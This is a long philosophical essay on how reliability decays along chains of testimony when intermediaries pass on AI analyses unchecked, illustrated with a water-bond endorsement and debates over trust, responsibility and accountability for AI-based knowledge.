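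A specific figure loses more reliability than a verdict as it passes along a chain. If an urn holds a huge number of tickets, a later witness will almost never correct a wrong report by accident, and Laplace's formula reduces to multiplying the witnesses' reliabilities together. In his example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, twenty successive witnesses, each 90 percent reliable, leave an event with a probability below one in eight. The same witnesses would leave a yes-or-no verdict with a probability of about 0.506. So a voter should expect a long chain to reduce the reliability of the association's exact cost figure more than that of its statement that the bond is worth the money.

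Laplace complained that historians had paid too little attention to this decay. The philosopher David Hume had already considered the problem in 1739, in *Of unphilosophical probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He granted that if each link in a chain of testimony were merely probable, historical evidence would eventually lose all its force, since "every new probability diminishes the original conviction". Yet it seemed absurd to him that later generations could ever doubt that Julius Caesar existed, as long as learning and printing continued.

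His answer was that the links in printed history are all of the same kind. Each edition comes from the one before it and depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so a reader who understands one step understands them all. This explains well why people go on believing in Caesar, because the mind moves easily along a series of identical steps. It is less convincing as a reply to the arithmetic, because a small chance of error at each step still adds up over a thousand identical steps. Laplace accepted that printing slows the decay but denied that it could stop it completely.

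Digital copying comes closer to Hume's ideal than his printers did. The aide in Representative Luna's office who pasted in Claude's answer, including its label, reproduced it perfectly, so e in the formula is nearly zero for that step. Verdicts change when people paraphrase, for example when an analyst shortens a memo for the board or a reporter turns a leaflet into a headline. Copying errors and missing checks are separate problems, because the most accurate relay is often one in which nobody has thought about the content.

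*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that the voter could make up for copying errors by listening to more chains if she knew exactly how often messages change on the way, although the number of independent sources she needs grows exponentially with the length of the chains. If she is even slightly unsure whether relays turn "no" into "yes" more often than the reverse, she learns nothing from long enough chains, no matter how many sources she hears, because she can't tell whether a majority for the bond means that the bond is good or that the people passing on the news lean slightly towards good news.

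A chain of three relays is too short for that result to apply in full, but the direction of the errors already matters. Suppose each relay turns a rejection into an approval 10 percent of the time and never does the opposite. A voter who hears an approval relayed three times should now be at 0.73 instead of 0.79, while a rejection that gets through keeps its full weight. An association that hopes to endorse the bond probably errs toward approval, and outsiders can't easily find out by how much.

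### When deferring makes endorsements better

The association's analyst may still have been right to rely on the AI, because the members who follow her can vote better than if she had done the work herself. Suppose that on her own she is right about such bonds 75 percent of the time. Her unaided endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and leaves the voter at 0.75. If she passes on the AI's verdict instead, the voter gets to 0.90, and wrong endorsements fall from one in four to one in ten.

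If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, the AI will be right in three out of four disagreements between them, so overruling it would usually introduce an error. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes this as the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgement tends to lower your accuracy, so you do best to replace your reasons with its verdict. The argument was originally about human authorities, and Lange thinks it has special appeal for AI systems that avoid fatigue and some human biases in narrow fields.

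Lange nevertheless rejects the conclusion in its strict form. A user may wrongly assume that a generally successful system has already taken her reasons into account. When she defers, she also gives up her own grounds for a belief and, if the system is opaque, gets no reasons to replace them. He proposes that she defer to a well-tested system by default, but hold back if the question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly hasn't considered. For example, an analyst who knows that the county is about to lose the right to fill the reservoir should hold back if the AI plausibly hasn't considered this.

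These exceptions matter less for routine questions, where the case for deferring is strong. But an analyst who defers no longer supplies a separate test, and that is a loss even if every one of her endorsements improves. If she had reached her own verdict first and published it beside the AI's, the voter could have compared the two. When both approve, the ratios multiply to 27 and the bond has a probability of 0.96. When the AI approves and the analyst doesn't, the probability is 0.75. The average is still 0.90, since they would agree on about 70 percent of the AI's approvals. But the separate verdicts would warn the voter which three in ten AI-approved bonds are doubtful, and pass-through removes that warning.

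The loss grows with the number of intermediaries. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent judges are each more often right than wrong, their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. List and Pettit (2003) argue in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* that people who understand the theorem are tempted to follow the majority instead of their own judgement. Each person who does so becomes more reliable, but if everyone does it before anyone has formed an independent opinion, the majority is no longer worth following.

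Groups face a similar temptation to defer when the better source is an AI. Suppose seven groups have analysts who are each right 75 percent of the time, independently of one another. A majority of the seven would be right 93 percent of the time. If all seven defer to an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, each group reasonably improves its own endorsements, but a voter who follows the majority drops from 93 percent to 90 because their errors are no longer independent. She also loses the information in the size of the majority, since the seven now always agree.

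It is less clear how often voters are in that position. A majority of five such groups would be right 89.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI, and a majority of three only 84 percent. Most people hear from a handful of intermediaries at best, and even without AI those intermediaries don't judge independently, because they read the same newspapers and watch what their allies endorse. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people who judge in sequence and may start following those before them. If everybody defers to the AI, the group is exactly as accurate as the AI. If people are individually right 70 percent of the time, the AI should lead only when it is right more than about 84.5 percent of the time. If they are right 75 percent of the time, the threshold is exactly 90 percent, so letting the AI in the water bond example lead would make the group neither more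 nor less accurate.

That threshold assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If spreading a falsehood does three times as much damage as missing a truth, the threshold rises to 96 percent. The case for universal deference therefore depends on how the AI compares with the intermediaries' combined judgment, and on how much harm a mistake does when they all make it at once. A single intermediary whose followers listen to nobody else has reason to defer as long as the AI is better than she is.

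### Good for people like you

An endorsement usually contains two claims. When a taxpayers' association supports a bond, members hear that the bond's benefits exceed its costs and that it is good for people like them. The second claim is often why they follow the association rather than a university economist. Lupia's drivers could treat the insurers' support for a measure as a reason to vote against it because they knew whose interests the insurers had in mind.

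An AI's verdict on whether a bond is worth its cost to the state as a whole may be weak evidence of whether it is good for the association's members. Suppose 80 percent of bonds that are worth their cost to the state are also good for members, and 10 percent of the remaining bonds are. If the association relays a favorable AI verdict about the state as a whole, a member should give the bond a 90 percent chance of being worth its cost to the state but only a 73 percent chance of being good for her (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1). She may take the endorsement to mean that the bond is good for her, even though no link in the chain has checked that.

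The association can still represent its members' interests when it uses AI if it builds those interests into the question. Its analyst might ask how the bond would affect the property tax on a typical member's house, insist that the answer include maintenance, and leave the calculation to the AI. The AI could still get the sums wrong, but it would be calculating something that matters to members. If she only asks whether the bond is a good idea, the AI's answer will rest on some weighting of taxpayers, farmers, renters and future residents that the association didn't choose and may not notice. Lange's point that AI systems escape the economic pressures on human experts is of limited help here, because members chose the association for sharing their interests, and an adviser without interests can't replace it in that role.

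The board can also protect its members' interests with a veto. It might refuse to endorse any bond that raises property taxes, whatever the analysis recommends. Members then learn something about the board's priorities even if nobody checked the numbers.

The same loyalty can make the factual claim less reliable, though. An analyst whose board wants to support the bond may reword her question until the AI approves. If she tries up to three times and each attempt has an independent chance of error, she will get an approval for 99.9 percent of sound bonds and 27.1 percent of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.7, and the voter's probability that the bond is sound should be 0.79. If the AI makes the same mistake every time, the ratio stays at 9. Voters would not see the failed attempts in the published endorsement.

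Framing can change what an endorsement seems to mean even when every statement is true. On a loan of $100 million, the state might repay $173 million over 30 years, which is less than a dollar a month for each of 500,000 households. The loan sounds expensive in a leaflet that gives the total and cheap in one that gives the monthly figure. Either leaflet could come from an AI draft that the analyst approved because the arithmetic was correct. The monthly average also doesn't show who pays, since owners of expensive houses may pay much more than a dollar and some tenants may pay nothing directly.

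Even the choice between two respectable measures can favour one group. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, gives the example of consumer prices. One kind of index follows the cost of a fixed basket of goods, while another allows for people switching to cheaper goods that suit them equally well. The first may be better for estimating basic living costs and the second for adjusting pensions, but neither is the only correct measure of inflation. If an AI projects water bills "after inflation", somebody has to ask which index it used and whether that index suits households that can't switch to a cheaper substitute for water.

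### Credibility carried too far

Lee uses price indexes to explain a more general mistake that she calls "inference by false ascent", a term from earlier philosophers of science. People take a measure designed for one concrete purpose, redescribe it as a measure of something more abstract, and then use it for other concrete purposes that the abstract description seems to cover. For example, librarians originally used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy. People came to describe it as a measure of "scientific impact", and then began using it to rate individual articles and their authors.

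Lee's main case is a set of AI models that predict whether a scientific study will replicate. The developers trained them on 96 psychology studies, labelling each by whether the team that repeated it judged that it had replicated. By that standard, 39 percent succeeded. Another reasonable standard is whether the old and new data combined support the original effect, and 68 percent met it. A repeat with too few participants can fail the first standard and still strengthen the case for the claim. The models' accuracy of 65 to 78 percent applies to the first standard, but the developers described them as predicting "replicability" and suggested that they could improve confidence in findings. Lee thinks the second standard is more appropriate for that use.

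People can also extend an intermediary's reputation beyond the work that earned it. The taxpayers' association earned its reputation because its staff added up the costs of local tax proposals correctly. Members came to describe it as reliable on taxes, then as reliable on public spending, and now they apply that description to an AI-written cost-benefit analysis of a reservoir. An AI's test results can be overextended just as easily. If a model scored 90 percent at predicting whether past bond projects would stay within budget, a voter can use that score to judge its budget predictions. The score doesn't measure how often the model is right about whether a reservoir is worth building, and still less about whether the reservoir would be good for her.

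Lee stresses that using a measure for a new purpose is not a fallacy if the measure is reliable for that purpose too. A model that forecasts construction costs well might also be good at judging whether projects are worth their cost, but someone has to test it on that question, and people have to agree on what the question is. Lee contrasts the philosopher Julian Reiss, who lets the public decide a measure's purpose when it will guide policy, with Helen Longino, whose account leaves room for scientists to dispute their own goals. Lee wants scientific communities to argue openly about what an AI tool is for and how reliably it does that job. For the water bond, the association's members have a good claim to decide whether "worth it" should mean worth it to the state or to them. They can do so only if the association tells them which of the two the AI was asked to judge.

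## Does the chain end in a human evaluator?

When an intermediary passes on a claim from an AI model's analysis without checking it, usually no person has weighed the evidence for that claim. People have judged related things, such as the studies in the model's training data or the model's answers to test questions. Philosophers disagree about whether those judgments are enough to justify relying on the claim.

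### Judging a claim and judging its source

The association's analyst can test the claim that the water bond is worth its cost by reading the engineers' estimates and working through the repayment schedule. She can also test the model that made the claim by checking how often it was right about earlier bonds. A good record makes all of the model's answers more credible, but only testing the claim itself could lead her to reject this answer while still trusting the model.

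Most people in any chain of deference check, at best, their source rather than the evidence. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a physicist who hears from a mathematician that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. Duede calls these higher-order reasons because they are reasons to believe that good first-order reasons exist, in this case the proof. They justify the physicist's belief only if someone has evaluated the proof, which is Hardwig's condition that a chain must end with someone who has the evidence.

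Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues from this division of labour that people have a duty to reason through claims themselves in fields where they have professional authority, and a duty to keep evaluating their sources in all other fields. By this standard, an analyst trained in public finance should work through the repayment schedule herself but may take the figure for the river's flow from a source whose reliability she has looked into.

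### Koskinen's argument

The most direct argument that AI breaks such chains is about science. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from a widely accepted account of how scientists share knowledge, which she calls the necessary trust view. Her argument has four steps:

1. Scientists who work together can't check everything their colleagues do, often because they lack the expertise. They have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable value judgements, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer real cases.
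2. Only an agent who can take responsibility is a suitable object of this trust. Anything else can be relied on, but reliance can only be disappointed, whereas trust can be betrayed.
3. AI systems can't take responsibility. This alone would not be a problem, because the same is true of microscopes. A scientist who doesn't understand an instrument can trust the people who designed it, as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers.
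4. Many AI systems have no such people behind them. Their epistemic opacity is "essential", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which means that human beings could never know all the relevant steps, however much they studied. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the output.

Koskinen concludes that scientists now depend on AI much as they depend on colleagues, but have no one they can trust to understand it. The best available account of shared knowledge therefore does not cover AI-based science, even if AI produces mostly correct results.

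One of Koskinen's examples is a small, colourful patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. If someone photographs a scene containing the printed patch, the software labels the picture a toaster, whatever else is in it. The reason is not entirely clear. Koskinen points out that a scientist would probably notice a seagull classified as a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious but less conspicuous error.

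Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers allow this only if the human can notice when something goes wrong, which the system's opacity often prevents. Andy Clark drops that requirement, arguing that people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that researchers hold memory to a stricter standard. Historians, for example, don't accept a witness's recollections without question.

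Koskinen accepts that opaque AI is harmless when scientists use it to find a hypothesis that they then justify by other means. The Vermont legislator used AI in roughly this way, finding California's data law through a language model and then asking a digital rights group about it. In pass-through, the intermediary leaves out the separate justification.

Voters are not part of the research teams that Koskinen describes. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* distinguishes experts' trust in each other's information from non-experts' trust in experts, which it argues depends on intermediaries. Koskinen's argument is about trust among experts, but if it succeeds, voters have a problem too, because they usually assume that the experts had good grounds for relying on one another.

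### Does anyone have to understand the system?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen asks for too much. Some AI systems used in science are simple enough for people to understand fully, and they often perform as well as opaque ones. For the rest, Peters thinks it matters whether "taking responsibility" means fully understanding how a system works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Developers can do the second with an opaque system.

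Peters argues that the demand for full understanding would rule out human science as well. Researchers don't know everything that goes on in their own minds, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be after-the-fact rationalisations. Outside controls such as training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results help compensate for this. Developers can set up similar controls for AI and let independent auditors check them. Peters also fears that Koskinen's view would let developers deny full responsibility for a product by pointing out that nobody understands it.

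Another of his examples is less convincing. Parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old, even when they have no idea why the child did it. This shows that someone can be liable for a system she doesn't understand, but not that she can answer for what the system claims. Paying for a broken window doesn't help a parent judge whether the child's account of the accident is true.

Koskinen replied in May 2024, and Peters quotes her main points in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen holds that scientists don't need transparent minds, because they can publicly give their colleagues everything needed to evaluate a conclusion. Someone who leaves data classification to an opaque system can't explain the criteria on request, as someone classifying by hand could, and so can't guarantee that the value judgements inside the system are acceptable. Koskinen agrees that developers are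 morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for their tools, but holds that they can't take "informed epistemic responsibility" for the choices a tool makes.

Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. To justify her diagnosis, the neuroradiologist points to the plaques in one region of the brain and cites her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. If that is a sufficient public justification, Peters argues, software that explains AI outputs can in principle provide one too. It can highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result and report the system's training and accuracy. Developers can test the highlighting by masking those parts and checking whether the system's performance drops. Peters admits that no such method is foolproof and suggests that trust should come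 in degrees.

His example combines evidence about the claim with evidence about the source. The radiologist's training and accuracy are reasons to believe her about any scan. The plaques are evidence about this patient, and a colleague can look at them and disagree. When an AI system highlights the same region, a doctor can examine it too, but then the doctor is evaluating the diagnosis itself. If no doctor looks, the patient depends on the system's general reliability.

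A language model's analysis of the water bond is easier to examine than a bare classification because it consists of figures and arguments, which a competent reader can test without knowing anything about the model. An intermediary could therefore meet Koskinen's demand for a public justification fairly easily, provided that someone examines the analysis. In pass-through, the arguments may be available to everyone without anyone examining them critically.

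### AlphaFold and the water bond

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses the case of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, to reject Koskinen's argument. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it. They need compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers must have carried out the tests properly. On this account, scientists still have to trust the testers, but the testers don't need to know how the system works.

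The tests of AlphaFold2 were unusually good because they checked its predictions against independent experimental results. The Decoder's *CASP15* explains that every two years since 1994, research groups have competed to predict protein structures that other scientists have found by experiment but not yet published. In the round that *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) describes, 48 of the structures came from X-ray crystallography and 49 from electron microscopy of frozen samples. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's predictions for single proteins were often about as accurate as experiments.

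But such a check covers one protein, and AlphaFold also makes predictions that nobody has tested. Zakharova argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) that these predictions can still be scientific knowledge. In her view, AlphaFold relies on implicit principles that humans can't read, and knowledge can be opaque to every individual as long as it has a proper function in the collective work of science. If she is right, a biologist can know a protein's structure from a prediction that no human has evaluated.

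Policy analysis has no test comparable to the protein competition. The competition's organisers have about a hundred experimental structures at a time, all hidden from the participants, and can measure how far each prediction is from the matching structure. The full cost of a water bond emerges over thirty years, and by then the association will have stopped using the model that assessed it. Testers could use old bonds instead, but the model's training data may include how those turned out.

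They would also struggle to find enough cases. Suppose the model judges 18 of 20 finished bonds correctly, or 90 percent. A model that was right only 75 percent of the time, like the association's unaided analyst in the earlier example, would still get 18 or more right in about 9 percent of such tests. With 100 bonds, that weaker model would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting 90 or more right, but few states could find that many comparable bonds.

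Even complete figures might not settle whether a bond was worth its cost. A drought can make a badly planned reservoir look like a good decision, and nobody can observe how the state would have fared without the reservoir. People who agree on the figures may still disagree about whether cheaper water for farmers justifies higher taxes in the cities.

Parts of a policy analysis resemble protein prediction because testers can compare forecasts of construction costs or tax revenue with what happened a few years later. An association could therefore follow Ortmann and rely on a well-tested model for those numbers, but it would need another basis for the overall verdict.

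Defenders of AI can fairly reply that nobody gives human policy analysts a blind test either. If the lack of one is a reason to reject the model's verdict on a reservoir, it is also a reason to doubt the economist's. An economist can partly make up for the missing record by explaining her reasoning and defending it against critics. A model can do the same, up to a point, if someone competent questions it and examines the answers.

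### Someone has to vouch for the machine

Ortmann's account relies on people who stand behind the tests. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a person must stand behind any machine output before others can use it as a reason for belief.

Sparrow and Flenady base this on the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion, which holds that someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons and to acting as though it were true. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to leave, doesn't grasp what he has said. Most philosophers who have considered the matter think machines can't be morally responsible for their outputs. Sparrow and Flenady infer that machines can't assert anything either, so their outputs are not testimony. They call an output "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for it.

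That seems too strong. In another of Brandom's examples, a parrot has learned to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot has no concept of red and cannot defend the claim, but a listener who knows how reliable it is can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. Likewise, if a model is right 90 percent of the time, its approval of a bond is evidence that the bond is sound, whether or not anyone vouches for the approval.

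The listener does need to know how reliable the parrot is, and Sparrow and Flenady hold that a person who draws conclusions from a machine's record is responsible for drawing them. This leaves a weaker version of their thesis, in which a machine's output can be evidence without being testimony, but a human must be answerable at least for the claim that the machine is reliable.

Sparrow and Flenady think that who may vouch for a machine depends on the community that will rely on it. The person usually needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, and some standing, such as membership of a professional association or a history of sound judgement. She doesn't have to explain its inner workings, but she can't escape her duty by saying "the machine said so", and the community may later decide that it was wrong to accept her word. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that people may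 be held to claims they never made or couldn't verify, a problem related to the better-known "responsibility gap" over harm caused by machines.

The taxpayers' association vouches for the cost analysis when it prints the conclusion under its letterhead, even if nobody there has read the analysis. West Midlands Police vouched for the claim that a football match had taken place when it had not. A reader can therefore easily find a human who has vouched for a claim, but this does not prove that any human has evaluated it.

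### Who might have evaluated it?

If nobody at the association judged the claim, someone further back might have, such as the people who wrote the model's training data. Hila argues that language models reliably transmit information that humans have already reasoned through. A model has no access to the reasons the information is well founded, so its knowledge is more like an animal's ability to recognise food than a scientist's understanding of a theory. On this account, the chain continues through the model to the economists and hydrologists whose work it learned from.

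This accurately describes what happens when a model reproduces the standard formula for loan repayments, but it doesn't fit the analysis of a bond that didn't exist when those people wrote. They may have established how much water reservoirs lose to evaporation or how often dams exceed their budgets, but the model selected these findings, applied them to this project and drew the conclusion. In Hardwig's scheme of five people, C and D did that kind of work, and they knew for themselves what followed from the facts they had taken on trust. Models have also found mathematical proofs that no human had worked out, so they can't only be passing on finished reasoning.

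Hila also warns that if people leave more of their reasoning to AI, they will produce less of the well-reasoned material that future models learn from. Hila allows that the problem might correct itself, because a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new incentives to reason.

Developers know more about the model than anyone else. They choose its training data, decide how to train it, test it on a wide range of tasks and correct faults, and Peters is right that these choices shape the result. But they have almost certainly never seen the association's question, and they may know too little about reservoirs to judge the answer.

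Some human evaluation is also indirect. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train models for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. A "judge" model scores the answers against written criteria. If people write the criteria, they have decided what a good answer should look like, but they may not have read the answers. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, warn that critical human review of AI could become obsolete as AI agents take over more of the work of producing knowledge.

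Benchmark testers come closer to being evaluators. They ask questions whose answers they have already established, so they have judged many claims on the evidence. A high score supports relying on the model for similar questions. Lee's warning about reusing measures for new purposes applies here, since a model can score well on economics exams and still be poor at deciding whether one county needs a reservoir. The testers have not judged the claim about the reservoir, and most would not say they had.

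Users who report mistakes often do judge particular answers, but they find only the mistakes they can notice. Suppose a model invents 100 references and makes 100 bad assumptions about the demand for water, and users notice and report 80 of the references and 5 of the assumptions. The developer will probably work on the references first. After a few rounds, users will have less to complain about, and the remaining errors will mostly be the kind they can't detect.

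### When may an intermediary defer?

An intermediary, such as the biologist with the untested protein, may be justified in accepting a claim that no human has evaluated. According to the track-record argument, she should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a better source, which is the replacement view, or what philosophers call preemptionism. Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the biologist treats the verdict as a strong reason and considers it together with her own.

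The two views often lead to the same conclusion. With the earlier figures, a bond that the model approves and the analyst would reject still has a 75 percent chance of being sound, so she should side with the model on either view. On the total evidence view, her confidence should be 75 percent instead of 90.

They give different answers when she has strong evidence of her own, such as a letter that withdraws the county's right to fill the reservoir. Suppose such letters are 30 times as common with unsound bonds as with sound ones. The model's approval alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the bond is sound, and the letter lowers them to 9 to 30, or a 23 percent chance. On a strict replacement view, she would have to set the letter aside and endorse the bond.

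The replacement view does guard against double counting. If the model's approval of the bond already reflects the letter, an analyst who subtracts for the letter again counts it twice. Lange's exception covers only evidence that the model's answer plausibly doesn't reflect. To apply it, the analyst needs to know roughly what the answer was based on, and she must have thought about the bond enough to recognise that the letter matters. An analyst who typed in a question and copied the answer has no reasons of her own to weigh, so for her the total evidence view amounts to replacement.

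Lange regards the extra work as an advantage, because experts who keep forming their own judgements are less likely to lose their skills. It also gives them a reason, apart from morality or law, to oversee AI, since somebody has to notice when an exception applies. But the extra work takes time, and the analyst may have turned to the model because she had no time to spare.

Few current AI systems satisfy Lange's conditions for authority. A system has to show sustained accuracy in its field, someone has to keep checking its reliability, and users need a way to notice when they should stop deferring. Lange thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical testing. A general chatbot that assesses a reservoir falls far short of that standard, even if its answer is excellent.

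### Does a good record support the next answer?

Duede doubts that a track record alone can justify relying on a deep learning model, the type of AI that includes language models. The record of deep learning as a whole is of little use, because researchers don't publish most of their failed models and one model's success doesn't guarantee another's. A particular model's record is more relevant, but Duede argues that it is still insufficient because scientists don't fully understand when these models will perform well on new data, and models with equally good test results can behave very differently in practice. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied and common that a test will miss many of them.

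People rely on other things they don't understand, so Duede compares AI with instruments and experts. Astronomers in the seventeenth century could use telescopes before anyone could explain the optics, because a stable physical process connected the image with the sky. A computer simulation has no such connection, but its users can examine the equations it follows. A deep learning model applies rules that it learned from data and that nobody can state in full. It also differs from an expert, because even if it has reasons for its output, people can't evaluate them.

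Duede nevertheless believes that scientists can be justified in relying on such models. He expects the justification to come from experiments on the models, and considers it a new kind, different from the justification for relying on instruments or experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that AI may be both instrument and expert, and defend the idea that it can be a source of authority.

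His 2022 comparison with experts is somewhat dated, because he was writing about systems that mainly classify and predict. Today's language models can write arguments, which specialists can evaluate. His doubts about track records still hold. A model's good record on rain-fed reservoirs is weak support for its conclusion about one fed by melting snow.

Ortmann and Duede may disagree less than they seem to. Ortmann requires evidence of reliability in the relevant context, and Duede explains why it is hard to tell where a context ends. Protein researchers can run more experiments to find out, but the analyst has to decide whether this bond is like the ones in the test, which requires some knowledge of reservoirs.

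### The sense in which nobody evaluated the claim

An evaluator doesn't have to be human. If the analyst gives the model the engineers' estimates and it works through them, it has arguably judged the claim on its evidence, and the chain ends there. If the model instead takes the cost from an old news article, it only relays the figure, and the chain goes back to whoever gave that figure to the newspaper. Marchal and colleagues would have little difficulty accepting an AI evaluator, because they define AI agents by what they do and leave open whether they have justified beliefs. Hila would reject the idea because a model can't reflect on why its evidence is good. A voter can't tell from the leaflet whether the model worked through the estimates or repeated the article, and the analyst may not know either.

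Pass-through therefore lacks a human evaluator only in the narrow sense that nobody has examined this particular analysis. Many people's judgements have gone into the model, and those people would have caught some of its mistakes. If it used the wrong formula for loan repayments, a benchmark tester would probably have found out. If it regularly underestimated building costs, someone could have discovered this by comparing its forecasts with finished projects. But if the analysis is wrong about the river that is supposed to fill this reservoir, only a person who examines it can notice.

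Chains without AI can have the same defect. A reporter who copies a statistic from a press release may be repeating a number that its publisher never checked. But she can usually try to trace it to the person who calculated it and ask how they did it. If she traces the water bond figure to a model, she can ask the model to explain how it produced the figure and have a specialist examine the explanation. If she doesn't, the most any human can tell her is how often the model has been right about other things.

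## Who answers for the error?

When an endorsement based on unchecked AI analysis turns out to be wrong, someone can usually be punished, but often nobody can explain the mistake. Courts handle this better than most institutions because a judge can demand reasons from whoever signed a document, and the opposing side has a motive to look for errors. Voters, readers and members of advocacy groups have much less power over the intermediaries they follow.

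Mark Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional body or an association's members. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose that ten years after the vote on the water bond, the reservoir is half empty and the taxpayers' association meets to discuss its endorsement. Members ask the analyst why she expected the river to fill the reservoir. She can read them her memo, but she can't answer further questions because she took the reasoning from the model and never examined it. Pass-through has weakened answerability but left liability in place, since the members can still dismiss her, vote out the board or stop paying their dues.

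Without an explanation, members can judge the association only by its results, which is a crude test. With the figures used earlier, 10 percent of the association's endorsements are wrong if it copies the AI, and about 4.5 percent are wrong if its analyst catches 60 percent of the false approvals. If members always left after the first bad bond, then over twelve endorsements they would abandon about 72 percent of the associations that copied the AI, but also about 42 percent of those that checked it. This test also requires members to eventually learn how every bond turned out, whereas a few questions about one memo could distinguish the two kinds of association in an afternoon.

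An analyst who had tested the model on 40 old bonds and found that it judged 37 correctly could at least explain why she trusted it. Members might reasonably accept that explanation for a routine forecast of interest costs, but it would not help them find out what went wrong with the river.

### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

Members also have to decide whom to question. The model's developer chose the training data, the analyst wrote the prompt, the board approved the memo, and a newspaper reported the endorsement. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

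Thompson rejected two simple solutions, blaming the person at the top for everything and blaming the whole organisation collectively. He preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. Ignorance does not excuse her if she was negligent in not knowing.

The analyst did not know that the model had treated a snow-fed river as a rain-fed one, but she put her name on the analysis knowing she hadn't checked it. The board may not have known that a model wrote the memo. If it didn't, its share of the blame depends on whether it ever asked how she worked. The newspaper's editor had less reason to be suspicious than the analyst or the board. Under Thompson's test, several people are therefore responsible to different degrees, which seems right. Pass-through is easier to judge than many failures of this kind, because each person knows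 whether she did her own check.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a harder problem. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns follows rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either group for what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

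The mistake about the snow fits Matthias's description of a responsibility gap fairly well, since the developer never saw the question and the analyst could not have predicted this particular error. But the endorsement leaves no such gap, because the analyst chose to rely on the answer, the board chose to publish it, and both could have taken no position on the bond. Matthias's argument would apply to them only if they had no real choice about using the model or following it.

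Someone may also take more of the blame than she deserves. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, and public accounts concentrated on them, although automation had left the pilots little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

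The association could treat its analyst the same way. Perhaps it cut its research staff from four people to one when it bought the AI subscription, and gave her until Friday to assess the bond. If the bond fails, the board can announce that an employee broke its rule that a human must check all AI output. The announcement would be true but would omit that the board had made the rule impossible to follow. Leaders are sometimes blamed too, though, as the retirement of the West Midlands chief constable shows.

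### Does an accurate decision need an explanation?

So far the forum has met because something went wrong. John Danaher (2016), a philosopher of law, argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* that people can have a legitimate complaint even when the algorithm is right. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people make decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

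1. Public decisions bind people whether or not they agree, so the procedures that produce them have to be legitimate as well as effective.
2. A legitimate procedure gives the people it affects a chance to take part and to understand the reasoning.
3. As officials rely more on algorithms whose reasoning people cannot follow, that chance shrinks.
4. The procedure therefore loses legitimacy, even if its decisions get better.

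Danaher drew on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone authority over them. He also distinguished opacity from secrecy about how institutions collect and use data. An institution can end secrecy by publishing what it does, but that does not help people who cannot follow the reasoning. He doubted that human reviewers would solve this problem, because they may not be able to follow the reasoning either.

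The best reply is that citizens have never followed the reasoning behind most public decisions. Few people who drink tap water could assess the toxicology behind the legal limit for arsenic, yet hardly anyone considers the limit illegitimate for that reason. On this view, a decision is legitimate if elected representatives set the goals, competent people test the methods, and anyone affected can challenge the result before a body that can change it. Officials could meet these conditions while using an opaque model.

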